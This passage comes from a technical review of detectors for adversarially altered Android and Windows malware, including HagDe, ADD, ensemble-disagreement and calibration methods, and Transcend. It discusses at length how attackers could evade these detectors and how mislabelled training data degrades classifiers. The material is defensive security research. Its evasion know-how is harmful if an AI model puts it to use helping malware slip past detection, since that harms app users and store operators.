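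Sigma-binary also changes only feature lists, not apps. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an entry in a competition for Android malware classifiers, which tests modified apps on a separate track for this reason. No one has reported building working apps from sigma-binary's changes to PAD-SMA's features, so its success rate on working apps could be well below 94.56%. However, Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that side-effect features only slightly weakened their own attacks on a similar set of Drebin features. An attack that needs about 13 changes also gives the attacker more room to make repairs than one that needs hundreds.

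Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used only Malscan. In its designers' tests, PAD-SMA had also done worse on Malscan than on Drebin, and *J* still curved upwards in some directions on Malscan, so PAD-SMA might hold up better on Drebin.

Some later defences still rely on long lists of attacks as evidence. *MalPurifier* describes a denoising autoencoder that tries to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier sees the app, but never flags a file as manipulated. It reports accuracy above 90.91% against 37 attacks, including the mixed attacks from the PAD experiments. PAD-SMA also scored well against a long list, but most of those attacks shared the same weaknesses. The strength of MalPurifier's evidence therefore depends on the strongest of the 37 attacks and how well that attack suits the defence.

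The choice of attack matters just as much in training. McFadden and colleagues trained one classifier on a full-knowledge version of their attack and another on an older attack. Neither attack succeeded more than 17% of the time against the first classifier, but the second classifier was over five times as vulnerable as the first to the newer attack. Even the first classifier became less robust as the attacker gained kinds of edits that the defender hadn't used in training.

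Both PAD studies also used apps from no later than 2018 and split them at random, so a model could be trained on newer apps than those it was tested on. Because Android apps and malware change over time, such tests can make a classifier look much better than it would be on next year's apps. An operator would have to keep retraining the classifier, which can make it less robust to attack. When McFadden and colleagues updated adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary training on newly labelled apps, the classifiers regained their accuracy on current apps but lost some of their robustness. They stayed both accurate and robust only when the updates included adversarial training.

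## Tests on working apps: HagDe and ADD

HagDe and ADD, two detectors published in 2025, were tested against attacks that, unlike sigma-binary, produce real Android apps. Both detectors caught most of the altered apps, but in nearly all of these tests the attacker did not know about the detector. HagDe's designers ran no adaptive attacks. ADD's designers ran two, but these used little of the information that an attacker aware of the detector could have.

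### The attacks used in the tests

Both teams used AdvDroidZero, an attack that He, Xia and colleagues (2023) designed for an attacker who doesn't know the classifier's features, parameters or training data. The attacker adds material from benign apps to a malicious one, submits the result to the classifier and uses its answer to decide what to add next.

HagDe was also tested against BagAmmo, an attack from *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). BagAmmo targets classifiers that use an app's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The attacker knows that the classifier uses this graph and sees whether it labels each app benign or malicious, but doesn't know how it groups the functions. BagAmmo adds function calls that never run. Its average success rate was above 99.9% against 32 versions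 of three kinds of classifier.

A malicious app may no longer do harm after an attack has rebuilt it. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran original and altered apps on a phone for four minutes each and checked whether the altered version still made the API calls they had recorded from the original. On average, AdvDroidZero produced an installable app from only 66 of 100 malicious apps, and 28 of the 50 altered apps they ran kept their behaviour. The published code for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues produced no working apps in this test. After repairs, the attack always evaded the classifier, but only 32 of 50 apps kept their behaviour.

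These failures matter less if a detector catches nearly everything. Suppose it catches 95 of 100 altered apps, and only 56 of the 100 still work. Even if the five it missed all work, it has missed only 9% of the apps that could do harm.

### How HagDe pushes an app

Most attacks stop as soon as the classifier labels the app benign, because further changes take time and might break the app. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that manipulated apps therefore tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label back. Their method, HagDe, changes every app slightly and measures how much the classifier's output shifts.

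The pushes need a gradient, which shows how the classifier's output changes as each feature changes. Many Android classifiers are random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees and have no useful gradient. HagDe therefore trains a substitute, a small neural network that learns to reproduce the classifier's labels. It then handles each app *x* as follows:

1. Record the label *y* that the substitute gives *x*, and the loss for that label. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the substitute assigns to *y*, so it is low when the substitute is confident.
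2. Move the app's features by a tiny random amount.
3. Push the features a distance of 0.032 in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and record the new loss. Do this 15 times.
4. Give the whole sequence of losses to a final classifier, a random forest, which decides whether the app is manipulated.

In symbols, each push changes the total displacement δ by

δᵢ = δᵢ₋₁ + 0.032 · *u*ᵢ

where *u*ᵢ is the direction of steepest increase, scaled to length 1.

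To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the substitute is 99% sure that an ordinary app is benign, and the pushes lower this to 97%. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03. For a manipulated app, confidence might fall from 60% to 20%, raising the loss from 0.51 to 1.61. The final classifier learns to tell such sequences apart.

Apart from the tiny random start, fifteen pushes move an app by at most 0.48, but switching one yes/no feature on or off takes a move of 1. The pushed app therefore has fractional features, which no real app could have. The defender can still use it, because the defender needs only the losses and never has to build the app.

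### HagDe's results

Zhang and colleagues trained the substitutes on apps drawn from a collection of 7,933 benign and 7,423 malicious ones from 2016 to 2020. They paired four attacks with different classifiers to make 15 attack patterns. The classifiers were versions of Drebin and of MaMaDroid, which summarises how often one group of functions calls another. The attacks were AdvDroidZero, BagAmmo and two versions of the attack in *Android HIV*, which had cut MaMaDroid's detection rate from 96% to 1%.

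The table gives F1 scores for spotting manipulated apps, averaged over the patterns for each attack.

| Attack | Patterns | HagDe | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Kernel density with uncertainty | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 3 | 88.5% | 78.8% | 76.2% | 65.4% |
| BagAmmo | 4 | 90.7% | 82.1% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Android HIV, Carlini–Wagner version | 4 | 95.9% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 72.4% |
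| Android HIV, saliency-map version | 4 | 95.4% | 90.5% | 67.5% | 30.6% |
| All patterns | 15 | 92.9% | 84.2% | 67.0% | 57.3% |

HagDe had the highest score in 14 of the 15 patterns. Against BagAmmo on one version of MaMaDroid, local intrinsic dimensionality scored 96.6% and HagDe 94.7%. Combining the two methods raised the overall average to 94.2%.

The pushes did not always help much. For one pattern with the saliency-map attack, the loss before any push alone gave an F1 score above 95%. In that case, HagDe was mostly measuring how uncertain the substitute model was about the app's label. The pushes helped more against BagAmmo, which doesn't follow gradients.

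Zhang and colleagues trained HagDe's final classifier on the same kinds of attack they tested it on. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. A version of HagDe tested on BagAmmo apps had therefore been trained on other BagAmmo apps. They also chose the size and number of the pushes using the same set of apps.

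Feature squeezing used a fixed threshold and had no training, but kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality had the same kind of training as HagDe, so HagDe's lead over those two is informative. The 92.9% doesn't show how HagDe would do against an attack it hadn't trained on, though. Training on BagAmmo and testing on AdvDroidZero would have given some idea. *GenDroid* (2023) presents an Android attack together with a detector for it, and the same caution applies to its reported detection rate of 95.71%.

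HagDe's false alarms would be a problem in an app store. Half the apps in the test were manipulated, and HagDe's average precision and recall were both 93.1%, which implies that it flagged about 7% of ordinary apps. If 100 of 10,000 submitted apps were manipulated, it would catch about 93 of them and also flag about 680 ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false positives remain a challenge on unbalanced data. For comparison, the Android malware competition described in *DeepTrust* measures robustness only for entries that wrongly flag at most 1% of benign apps.

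Some of the false alarms show that HagDe responds to an app's closeness to the boundary. One was an antivirus app that asked for 45 permissions, including sensitive ones that malware often requests. Nobody had tampered with it, but it lay near the boundary because it resembled malware, and HagDe can't easily distinguish such an app from one that an attacker has moved there.

### An attacker who goes further past the boundary

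HagDe relies on attackers stopping early. An attacker who kept changing the app until the classifier was confident it was benign might produce a loss sequence like that of an ordinary benign app. Zhang and colleagues did not run this attack, but they give three reasons to expect it to fail.

One is that the attacker couldn't tell which changes move an app away from the decision boundary. AdvDroidZero receives only the classifier's label, benign or malicious, and once that label is "benign", further changes will usually leave it the same. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who sees only labels and does nothing more with them. But HagDe trains its substitute from the classifier's labels, and an attacker could train one too and read the confidence from it.

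They also point out that every extra change might break the app. *DroidBreaker* supports this for AdvDroidZero in its tests, but it also introduces an attack that makes far smaller changes. That attack altered about 330 components per app on average, compared with 3,800 to 9,300 for AdvDroidZero. Scano and colleagues ran 50 of the altered apps, and 46 kept their behaviour. An attacker using such a method has more room to keep making changes before the app breaks.

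Their last reason is that a long attack leaves other traces, such as an unusual number of the code blocks that BagAmmo uses to hide its added calls. A defender could count those blocks with a separate detector for BagAmmo, but HagDe doesn't do this, and nobody has tested how well it would work.

Some attacks already go past the boundary, including Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which has a high-confidence setting for doing so. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses a language model to guide an attack on Drebin features that also aims for high confidence, though it changes feature lists rather than apps. Zhang and colleagues say that HagDe is more likely to miss an app that imitates benign software so well that the classifier is confident it is benign. They expect heavy imitation to leave signs such as a larger file, and plan to add features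 that would catch it.

HagDe has nearly the opposite weakness to kernel density and DLA, which caught heavily altered apps but missed lightly altered ones. Using both kinds of detector might leave an attacker only a narrow range in how much to alter an app without being caught. Combining HagDe with local intrinsic dimensionality gave a better score, which is slight evidence for this, but again the attackers weren't trying to avoid either one.

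### Whether an app's features fit together

ADD looks for a different sign of tampering. *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (He, Cavallaro and Ji, 2025) starts from the fact that an attacker who must keep an app working can change only some of its features. The attacker will normally choose the changes that do most to get the app classified as benign, and those changes may not fit the rest of the app.

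The ADD paper's example is spyware that records meetings and poses as a music app. Its microphone permission, audio-processing functions and name all fit a music app. To fool the classifier, an attack might add location or camera permissions, which are common in benign apps but have little to do with playing music. ADD tries to detect that mismatch.

ADD first needs a list of the features an attacker can change. To make it, He and colleagues applied each edit that AdvDroidZero can make to two nearly empty apps created from standard templates, and listed every feature that changed. For a version of Drebin with 10,000 features, the list contained 226, and ADD treats the other 9,774 as fixed.

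Two neural networks then each turn one group of features into 32 numbers. If *P*(*x*) is the result for the changeable features and *Q*(*x*) the result for the fixed ones, the incompatibility score is the distance between them:

*D*(*x*) = ‖*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)‖

Training should give benign apps low scores, ordinary malware higher scores and manipulated malware the highest. The defender has no samples from the real attacker, so ADD makes its own. It randomly alters the changeable features of a malicious app until the classifier labels the feature list benign, which is much faster than building an app. The training loss is the sum of three averages, where *b* is a benign app, *m* an ordinary malicious app and *a* an artificially altered one:

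*L* = avg *D*(*b*) + avg max(*D*(*b*) − *D*(*m*) + 1, 0) + avg max(*D*(*m*) − *D*(*a*) + 1, 0)

The first term pulls the scores of benign apps towards zero. The second is zero only when malware scores at least 1 higher than the benign app paired with it, and the third only when altered malware scores at least 1 higher than ordinary malware. If *b*, *m* and *a* score 0.2, 1.0 and 2.3, the loss is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The paper prints *D*(*m*) and *D*(*a*) the other way round in the last term, which would train altered malware to score lower than ordinary malware. This is presumably a misprint, since the text states the opposite aim.

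ADD sets its threshold, τ, without using manipulated apps. It takes benign apps that were in neither the training set nor the test set and that the classifier correctly passed, and sets τ so that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, score above it. It does this after each round of training and keeps the version of the detector that catches the most ordinary malware the classifier missed.

In use, ADD runs in conservative mode. It rechecks only apps that the classifier labels benign, and treats any that score above τ as malicious.

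### ADD against unaware attackers

He et al. used 135,859 benign and 15,778 malicious apps from 2016 to 2018. In the more realistic of two set-ups, they trained on apps from 2016 and 2017, set the threshold on apps from the first part of 2018 and tested on later ones. In the other, they split the apps at random. They attacked up to 1,000 malicious apps per classifier with AdvDroidZero and two other attacks, allowing ten queries per app.

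The table shows the AdvDroidZero results for the time-ordered set-up. The middle columns give the share of successful attacks that ADD then stopped when its threshold let it flag at most 10%, 5% or 1% of the benign apps that the classifier had correctly passed. Drebin-DL uses Drebin's features with a neural network, and APIGraph groups API calls with similar meanings.

| Classifier | Attack success without ADD | Stopped at 10% | Stopped at 5% | Stopped at 1% | Missed ordinary malware caught at 5% |
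|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 63.8% | 97.5% | 94.3% | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| Drebin-DL | 71.3% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 63.7% | 47.2% |
| APIGraph | 73.4% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| MaMaDroid | 93.5% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 83.8% | 39.8% |

Results for the other two attacks were similar. At the 5% setting, ADD stopped between 89% and 96% of them. The 1% setting, which is closer to what an app store could accept, was less reliable and in the worst case stopped only 46.7%. The random split made ADD look better, especially at the 1% setting. For Drebin-DL at that setting, ADD stopped 89.5% of AdvDroidZero attacks with a random split and 63.7% when the test apps were newer than the training apps.

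The last column suggests that ADD partly works as a second malware classifier, as PAD's detector did. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ordinary apps are malicious. At the reported precision and recall, Drebin alone would catch 82 and wrongly block about 16 benign apps. Drebin and ADD together, with ADD at the 5% setting, would catch about 92 and wrongly block about 61. Lowering Drebin's own cut-off would also catch more malware and raise more false alarms, so part of the benefit may not require a detector.

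He and colleagues did compare ADD with hardened models. On the newer apps, FD-VAE stopped between 70% and 82% of AdvDroidZero attacks, and adversarial training stopped between 2% and 47%. But the adversarial training used the same random alterations as ADD, not strong attacks like those used to train AT-MaxMA. He and colleagues also report no false positive rates for FD-VAE or adversarial training, which may have stopped fewer attacks than ADD partly because they blocked fewer benign apps.

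ADD can't easily separate MaMaDroid's features into changeable and fixed ones, so the researchers used a detector built on Drebin's features to recheck MaMaDroid's classifications. The detector did as well there as elsewhere. It relied on features that an attack aimed at MaMaDroid isn't designed to manipulate.

### ADD's two adaptive attacks

In one adaptive test, the attacker treated the classifier and ADD as a single system and used AdvDroidZero to alter each app up to ten times, getting the combined verdict after each attempt. In the other, the attacker could see ADD's scores. AdvDroidZero made ten altered versions of each app, and the attacker submitted the one with the lowest incompatibility score. Both tests started with 100 malicious apps and used ADD's 5% setting.

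The table shows attack success rates against the newer apps. Each value in the unaware column is AdvDroidZero's success rate without ADD multiplied by the share of attacks that ADD failed to stop.

| Classifier | Unaware attacker | Attacker using the combined verdict | Attacker choosing the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 3.6% | 1.37% | 0.00% |
| Drebin-DL | 3.7% | 4.40% | 3.37% |
| APIGraph | 5.6% | 6.00% | 15.00% |
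| MaMaDroid | 4.9% | 11.48% | 12.00% |

With the random split, neither adaptive attack succeeded more than 4% of the time.

He and colleagues conclude that ADD strongly resists adaptive attacks. The numbers may also be low because the attacks were weak, since against Drebin both did worse than the attack that didn't know about the detector. The samples are small and the tests used different apps, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. Even so, knowing about the detector gave the attacker almost no advantage on two of the four classifiers, as one would expect if the attack hardly used that knowledge.

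Ten queries is also a low limit. In the *DroidBreaker* tests, which did not involve ADD, raising the limit from 10 to 40 increased AdvDroidZero's average success rate from 68.5% to 84% on apps from 2018 and from 11% to 31% on newer ones.

The attacker who could see ADD's scores used them only to choose among finished apps. AdvDroidZero made all ten versions only to fool the classifier, so none of them came from a search for a low incompatibility score. The test also started only from apps that ADD treated as malicious before any changes, which leaves out the malware that would have been easiest to get past it. A stronger attacker would look for changes that get past both models at once, as the adaptive attacks on PAD did. The gradients of ADD's two networks could guide such a search on feature lists, though the attacker would still have to build the app.

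### An attacker who adds only what fits

The most direct challenge to ADD would be an attacker who adds only features that suit the app. For example, the spyware posing as a music app might add features common in real music apps instead of location and camera permissions. He and colleagues did not test this attacker. They argue that attackers face a trade-off, because the features that lower the malware score most are unlikely to be the most compatible ones. That is plausible, but an attacker only needs enough compatible features to get the app classified as benign, even if they aren't the most effective ones. Nobody has measured how often enough such features exist.

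ADD's training gives some reason for doubt. Its artificial samples contain random changes, so the detector learns that random combinations don't fit, but it is never trained on carefully chosen ones. ICNN, which was trained on scrambled feature lists, had a similar gap.

The nearest existing attack is *EvadeDroid*, which takes material from benign apps whose low-level instructions resemble the malware's. He and colleagues cite it as the source of one of their three attacks, and at the 5% setting ADD stopped that attack 92% to 96% of the time on newer apps. But similar instructions don't guarantee that an app's permissions fit its purpose, and the attack wasn't designed to lower ADD's score. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) discusses Windows malware designed to pass for one particular category of benign software, such as office applications. An Android attack designed to do the same would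 test ADD's idea more directly.

The list of changeable features may also be too short, because it came from AdvDroidZero's edits. An attacker with other methods may be able to alter features that ADD treats as fixed. The *DroidBreaker* attack, for example, can add API calls and web addresses to an app and also hide some that are already there. Testing edits on nearly empty apps can't reveal which features an attacker could hide, because those apps contain almost nothing to hide.

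If the list were complete, ADD could be compared with a simpler defence, a classifier that ignores the 226 changeable features. It might miss more ordinary malware, but no permitted change could affect its output. Gimenez and colleagues follow a related approach with ERDALT, a framework for Windows programs that learns from example attacks what an attacker can change and builds that knowledge into the classifier.

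### ADD and commercial antivirus products

He and colleagues also used VirusTotal to attack commercial scanners. They altered 1,000 malicious apps from 2018, using ten queries for each, and counted an attack as successful if fewer scanners flagged the app than before. The successful attacks produced 805 altered apps. ADD, trained on the researchers' own classifiers, caught about 96% of them at the 5% setting and 76% to 85% at the 1% setting.

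ADD did less well on newer malware. The attack produced 649 altered apps from 1,000 malicious apps from 2022, and ADD caught 76% to 78% of the altered apps at the 5% setting and 51% to 60% at the 1% setting. The detector was about four years out of date, and He and colleagues suggest regular retraining.

The newer collection contains only malware, so it can't be used to measure the false positive rate. A threshold that flags 5% of benign apps from 2018 might flag many more from 2022, since benign apps change too. Without that rate, it is hard to say how useful a detection rate of 76% to 78% would be.

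An app could also succeed in this test while many scanners still flagged it, and the added features may not have caused the drop in detections. Scano and colleagues found that signing malicious apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, reduced the average share of scanners that flagged them from 27% to 22%. Their attack reduced it to 13%.

### Windows programs

Research on Windows has focused on hardening the classifier. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), for instance, simulates an adaptive attacker with MAB-Malware, a program that learns by trial and error which edits help a file evade detection. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) examines detectors that run several models in sequence and notes that few studies have looked at them. Rosenberg and colleagues' sequence squeezing is still one of the closest Windows counterparts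 to HagDe and ADD.

A shortage of altered files has been one obstacle. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) released two sets of altered Windows malware, with 44,347 and 33,596 files. They used five attack programs in six configurations and kept at most one altered version of each original. They scored every file with EMBER and with EMBER2024, a newer and more robust classifier, and also provide some VirusTotal results.

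With this, a researcher could run the test that HagDe lacked, training a manipulation detector on files from some of the attack programs and testing it on files from the others. If the detection rate fell sharply, the detector would have learned traits specific to particular programs. File size is one likely trait, because one of the five programs made files in the second set more than ten times larger on average, before the researchers selected which versions to keep.

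Anyone using the files would need to filter them first. Of the originals that EMBER had detected, 98.4% in one set and 92.2% in the other evaded it after alteration. But EMBER had already missed many of the originals, so only a little over half of the 77,943 files went from detected to undetected. The attack programs were much less successful against EMBER2024, and most leading antivirus products resisted them fairly well. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still work.

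They also used the altered files to show how mislabelled samples can damage a classifier. In a test set, 26.1% of the altered files evaded the classifier before any were added to its training data. This rose to 92.8% when altered files wrongly labelled benign made up 0.5% of the training data, while accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. Adding correctly labelled altered files made the classifier harder to evade. An operator could introduce the same kind of error without noticing by retraining on files that neither the classifier nor the adversary detector flagged.

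All the files come from attacks that were not designed to evade manipulation detectors, so they can only test a detector against attackers who are unaware of it. To test it against adaptive attackers, who try to evade it as well, researchers would have to generate new files against that specific detector.

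## Model disagreement and uncertainty as signs of manipulation

HagDe and ADD each train an extra model to detect tampering. A check that takes less computation uses information that the malware classifier already produces. Many classifiers combine the votes of hundreds of small models, and if the votes on a file are split, the classifier may be unable to classify it reliably. Other classifiers give a probability, and a value near 50% suggests the same thing.

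### Counting the votes of an ensemble

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, proposed a method of this kind called mutual agreement analysis. They tested it mainly on PDFrate, which looks for malicious PDF documents. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and it reads 202 properties of a document's structure and metadata, such as the number of scripts. Its score *v* is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and a score above 50% normally means that the document is malicious. The agreement between the trees is

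*A* = 2 × |*v* − 0.5|

which is 1 if the trees are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. If *A* is below 0.5, so that the score lies between 25% and 75%, the system returns "uncertain" instead of a label. The vote counts below are invented.

| Votes for "malicious" | Agreement | Ordinary label | Label with the uncertain band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 of 1,000 | 0.88 | malicious | malicious |
| 620 of 1,000 | 0.24 | malicious | uncertain |
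| 410 of 1,000 | 0.18 | benign | uncertain |
| 180 of 1,000 | 0.64 | benign | benign |

Suppose an attacker alters the first document until only 410 trees vote against it. That fools PDFrate, but the document now falls in the uncertain band. To evade both the classifier and the uncertainty check, the attacker has to reduce the count to 250 votes.

The method depends on the trees making different mistakes. Each tree learns from random subsets of the training documents and features. The trees mostly agree about documents that resemble the training data, but they extrapolate differently when a document is unlike anything in it.

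Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents from a monitor of real web and email traffic, 273 of them malicious. A version trained on 10,000 publicly listed documents marked 1.6% of the benign documents as uncertain. A version trained on more than 100,000 documents, whose exact list is not public, marked 0.46% as uncertain. The 0.2% reported in the paper's conclusion is for the first version after retraining with another 10,000 documents from the same network. Adding only the 200 of those new documents that the first version had marked uncertain or malicious worked almost as well, so the uncertain files were the most useful ones to label.

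Before retraining, neither version gave any of the 273 malicious documents a score below 50%, so the uncertain band caught no extra malware in ordinary traffic. An analyst reviewing the first version's 1,630 uncertain documents would have found 19 malicious ones, all of which PDFrate would have caught anyway. After retraining, 14 malicious documents scored just under 50%, and the band caught them.

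### Results against known attacks

The band made a much larger difference against documents built to evade PDFrate. The table shows how many of 100 malicious documents got past the version of PDFrate trained on public data. The first four attacks add decoy content to a malicious document and differ in how much the attacker knows about PDFrate. The other three hide malicious content inside an ordinary document.

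| Attack | Score of 50% or less | Score of 25% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys, attacker knows the features | 72 | 2 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the training data | 74 | 10 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the type of classifier | 85 | 7 |
| Decoys, attacker knows all three | 95 | 33 |
| Hidden program | 99 | 77 |
| Hidden script | 97 | 30 |
| Hidden PDF | 100 | 93 |

The version with more training data did far better against hidden programs and scripts, none of which scored 25% or less. But 81 of the 100 hidden PDFs still went undetected. PDFrate didn't unpack the compressed data that held the second document, so none of its trees could detect anything wrong. Checking for disagreement can't help when every member of an ensemble misses the same thing.

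An operator can widen the band to let fewer malicious documents through, but this also marks more benign documents as uncertain. On the decoy attack by someone who knew the features and type of classifier but not the training data, the better-trained version let through 12 documents with a band from 35% to 65%, 7 with the usual band, and none with a band from 10% to 90%. Across the same three bands, the share of benign documents marked uncertain rose from 0.26% to 0.46% and then 1.27%.

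These attacks came from earlier studies, and their designers had not planned for an uncertain band. The strongest decoy attack came closest to an adaptive one, because it tested several versions of each document on a copy of PDFrate and kept the one with the best score. It also got the most decoy documents past the band.

The agreement *A* depends only on the score *v*, so the check adds no information to the classifier's score. In conservative mode, it is the same as lowering PDFrate's cut-off from 50% to 25%, which would raise the false positive rate from 0.24% to 1.7% for the version trained on public data. Smutz and Stavrou accept that some operators will use the method just to adjust the cut-off, but they expect the most benefit from sending uncertain files to a different kind of analysis. An adaptive attacker only has to lower the score far enough, because this also produces agreement.

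Smutz and Stavrou considered gradient-based attacks impractical against random forests, whose decision boundaries are complex and partly random, but an attacker doesn't need a gradient. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) presents two algorithms for finding changes that flip a forest's label, one of which finds the smallest such change. In its tests on images of handwritten digits, random forests were extremely easy to evade. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) attacked PDFrate and a second PDF classifier with random changes and repeated trials, and found evasive versions of all 500 malicious documents they tried. They aimed for a benign label, so the result doesn't show how many of the documents would also have scored below 25%.

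### Making the members differ

Smutz and Stavrou also built an ensemble from 100 support vector machines, classifiers that each draw a single boundary between benign and malicious documents. A gradient attack on one such classifier had made it rate malicious documents as about 91% likely to be benign. When each of the 100 used about a tenth of the features, chosen at random, the ensemble classified only 3% to 8% of the attacked documents as benign and most of the rest as uncertain. Giving each classifier different training documents but all the features stopped none of the attacks.

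The results depended heavily on the share of features each classifier used. With 12.5%, the ensemble stopped at most 5 of 100 attacked documents, and with 5% it correctly passed only 2 of 100 benign ones. The attack also targeted a single classifier, so its failure is weak evidence that the ensemble would withstand an attacker who targets all 100.

An ensemble's members can differ more if they are different kinds of detector. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) altered Windows programs to evade one of three detectors: a neural network that reads raw bytes, a random forest that reads extracted features, and a method that compares files by their hashes. Programs altered to evade one detector were generally much less effective against the other two, and a majority vote substantially reduced the attacks' effect. Salman and colleagues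 argue that evading all three together would take many more changes, and they found that a model could learn to recognise heavily changed programs.

### Unfamiliar Android malware

For the Android test, Smutz and Stavrou trained a random forest on 891 features derived from Drebin's. With the usual band, the forest marked 4.5% of benign apps and 14.9% of malicious apps uncertain. They then left one malware family at a time out of the training data. On average, the forest marked 75.2% of the missing family uncertain and another 8.2% malicious, while Drebin's original classifier detected 50.6%.

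That comparison favours the forest, because Drebin's classifier ran at a false positive rate of about 1%, while the forest marked about 4.9% of benign apps uncertain or malicious. The test also included no adversarially altered malware. It shows that disagreement can usefully reveal a new family, so the operator can't tell from an uncertain result whether anyone has manipulated the app.

### Probabilities from neural networks

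A neural network's probability often overstates how reliable its answer is. Calibration methods try to correct this, so that about 80% of the apps given an 80% probability of being malicious really are. Before PAD, Deqiang Li's team tested whether better probabilities would reveal unfamiliar and manipulated apps. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, combined four Android classifiers with six approaches to calibration:

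- leaving the network unchanged
- temperature scaling, which rescales the network's output after training
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten predictions made with random parts of the network switched off
- variational Bayesian inference, which learns a range for each weight and averages ten predictions with weights drawn from those ranges
- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks
- an ensemble in which some networks count for more than others

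They measured uncertainty mainly by entropy. If *p* is the probability that an app is malicious,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If a classifier gives an app a 50% probability of being malware, the prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. At 1% or 99%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. The defender ignores the classifier's label if the entropy is above a threshold.

In the first test, classifiers trained on Drebin apps labelled 12,383 malicious and 340 benign apps from VirusShare, another malware collection. The accuracy of a plain network using Drebin features fell from 99.3% to 64.0%. Variational inference raised it to 82.7%, and excluding the most uncertain apps improved the results further. Excluding apps helped the plain networks less, because they gave many apps an entropy of zero even when the label was wrong.

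In the second test, Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016 to see how they handled change over time. Accuracy fell as the apps got newer, yet most of the classifiers still gave most apps a low entropy. Li and colleagues concluded that calibration couldn't deal with this kind of change effectively, though variational inference looked promising.

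The third test ran all the classifiers on 1,100 malicious Drebin apps that had been altered to fool a substitute network that used Drebin features. One attack combined several gradient-based searches, and the other imitated benign apps. The table shows the share of malicious apps that each classifier still caught.

| Classifier and what it reads | No attack | Gradient attack | Gradient attack, ensemble of ten | Mimicry | Mimicry, ensemble of ten |
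|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin: Drebin features | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.1% | 64.8% |
| MultimodalNN: five kinds of feature | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| DeepDroid: sequences of instructions | 91.6% | 85.5% | 90.6% | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| Droidetec: sequences of API calls | 98.1% | 66.0% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 96.2% |

Five of the six versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN assigned the altered apps almost zero probability of being malicious, and temperature scaling raised it only to about 1% or less. Entropy and the disagreement among the ten networks in an ensemble were therefore both close to zero, so no useful threshold on either would have flagged these apps.

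The attacker didn't need to know about the uncertainty check. Strong attacks push an app well past a substitute network's decision boundary, and other networks that use similar features tend to misclassify it confidently too. DeepDroid and Droidetec did better because they use different features, which the attack changed only as a side effect. An attack aimed at these two models might have done more damage, but Li and colleagues had no effective way to build one.

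### Rejecting apps that no longer fit

Malware classifiers also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them, because new kinds of software appear and malware authors change their methods. This is called concept drift. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) presented a system that rejects a classifier's answer if the file fits badly with earlier files of the predicted class. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster successor called Transcendent.

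Both use conformal evaluation. It starts with a measure of how badly a file fits its class. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, the measure can be closeness to the decision boundary. The system then compares a new file with calibration files, whose true labels it knows:

credibility = share of calibration files in the predicted class that fit at least as badly as the new file

Suppose Drebin labels a new app benign, and there are 1,000 benign calibration apps. If only 30 of them are at least as close to the boundary as the new app, the new app's credibility is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.10 for benign apps, the system rejects the label and sends the app for analysis. If the new app were farther from the boundary than 700 of the calibration apps, its credibility would be at least 0.70, and the system would keep the label.

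The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data, compared with 11.5 hours for the fastest version of Transcendent. That version sets aside one part of the training data for calibration. Another version divides the data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and accepts a label if it passes most of the ten resulting checks.

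"Transcending Transcend" trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018, using a total of 259,235 apps. Without rejection, the F1 score averaged about 0.48 over the four years. It averaged 0.95 on the apps whose predicted labels were accepted by the ten-part version of the rejection method. Rejecting apps only when the classifier's probability was too low gave 0.53. These results are better evidence than those in the original Transcend paper, which simulated drift by joining two different collections and so made the change unnaturally sharp.

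The improvement required many rejections. Barbero and colleagues allowed a rejection rate of up to 15% during calibration, and rejections rose over the years to an average of 26 apps a day. In two versions of Transcendent, every rejected malicious app was one that Drebin would have missed. However, the F1 score doesn't count correct benign labels, so it doesn't show how many harmless apps the system rejected unnecessarily.

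### Attacks on drift detectors

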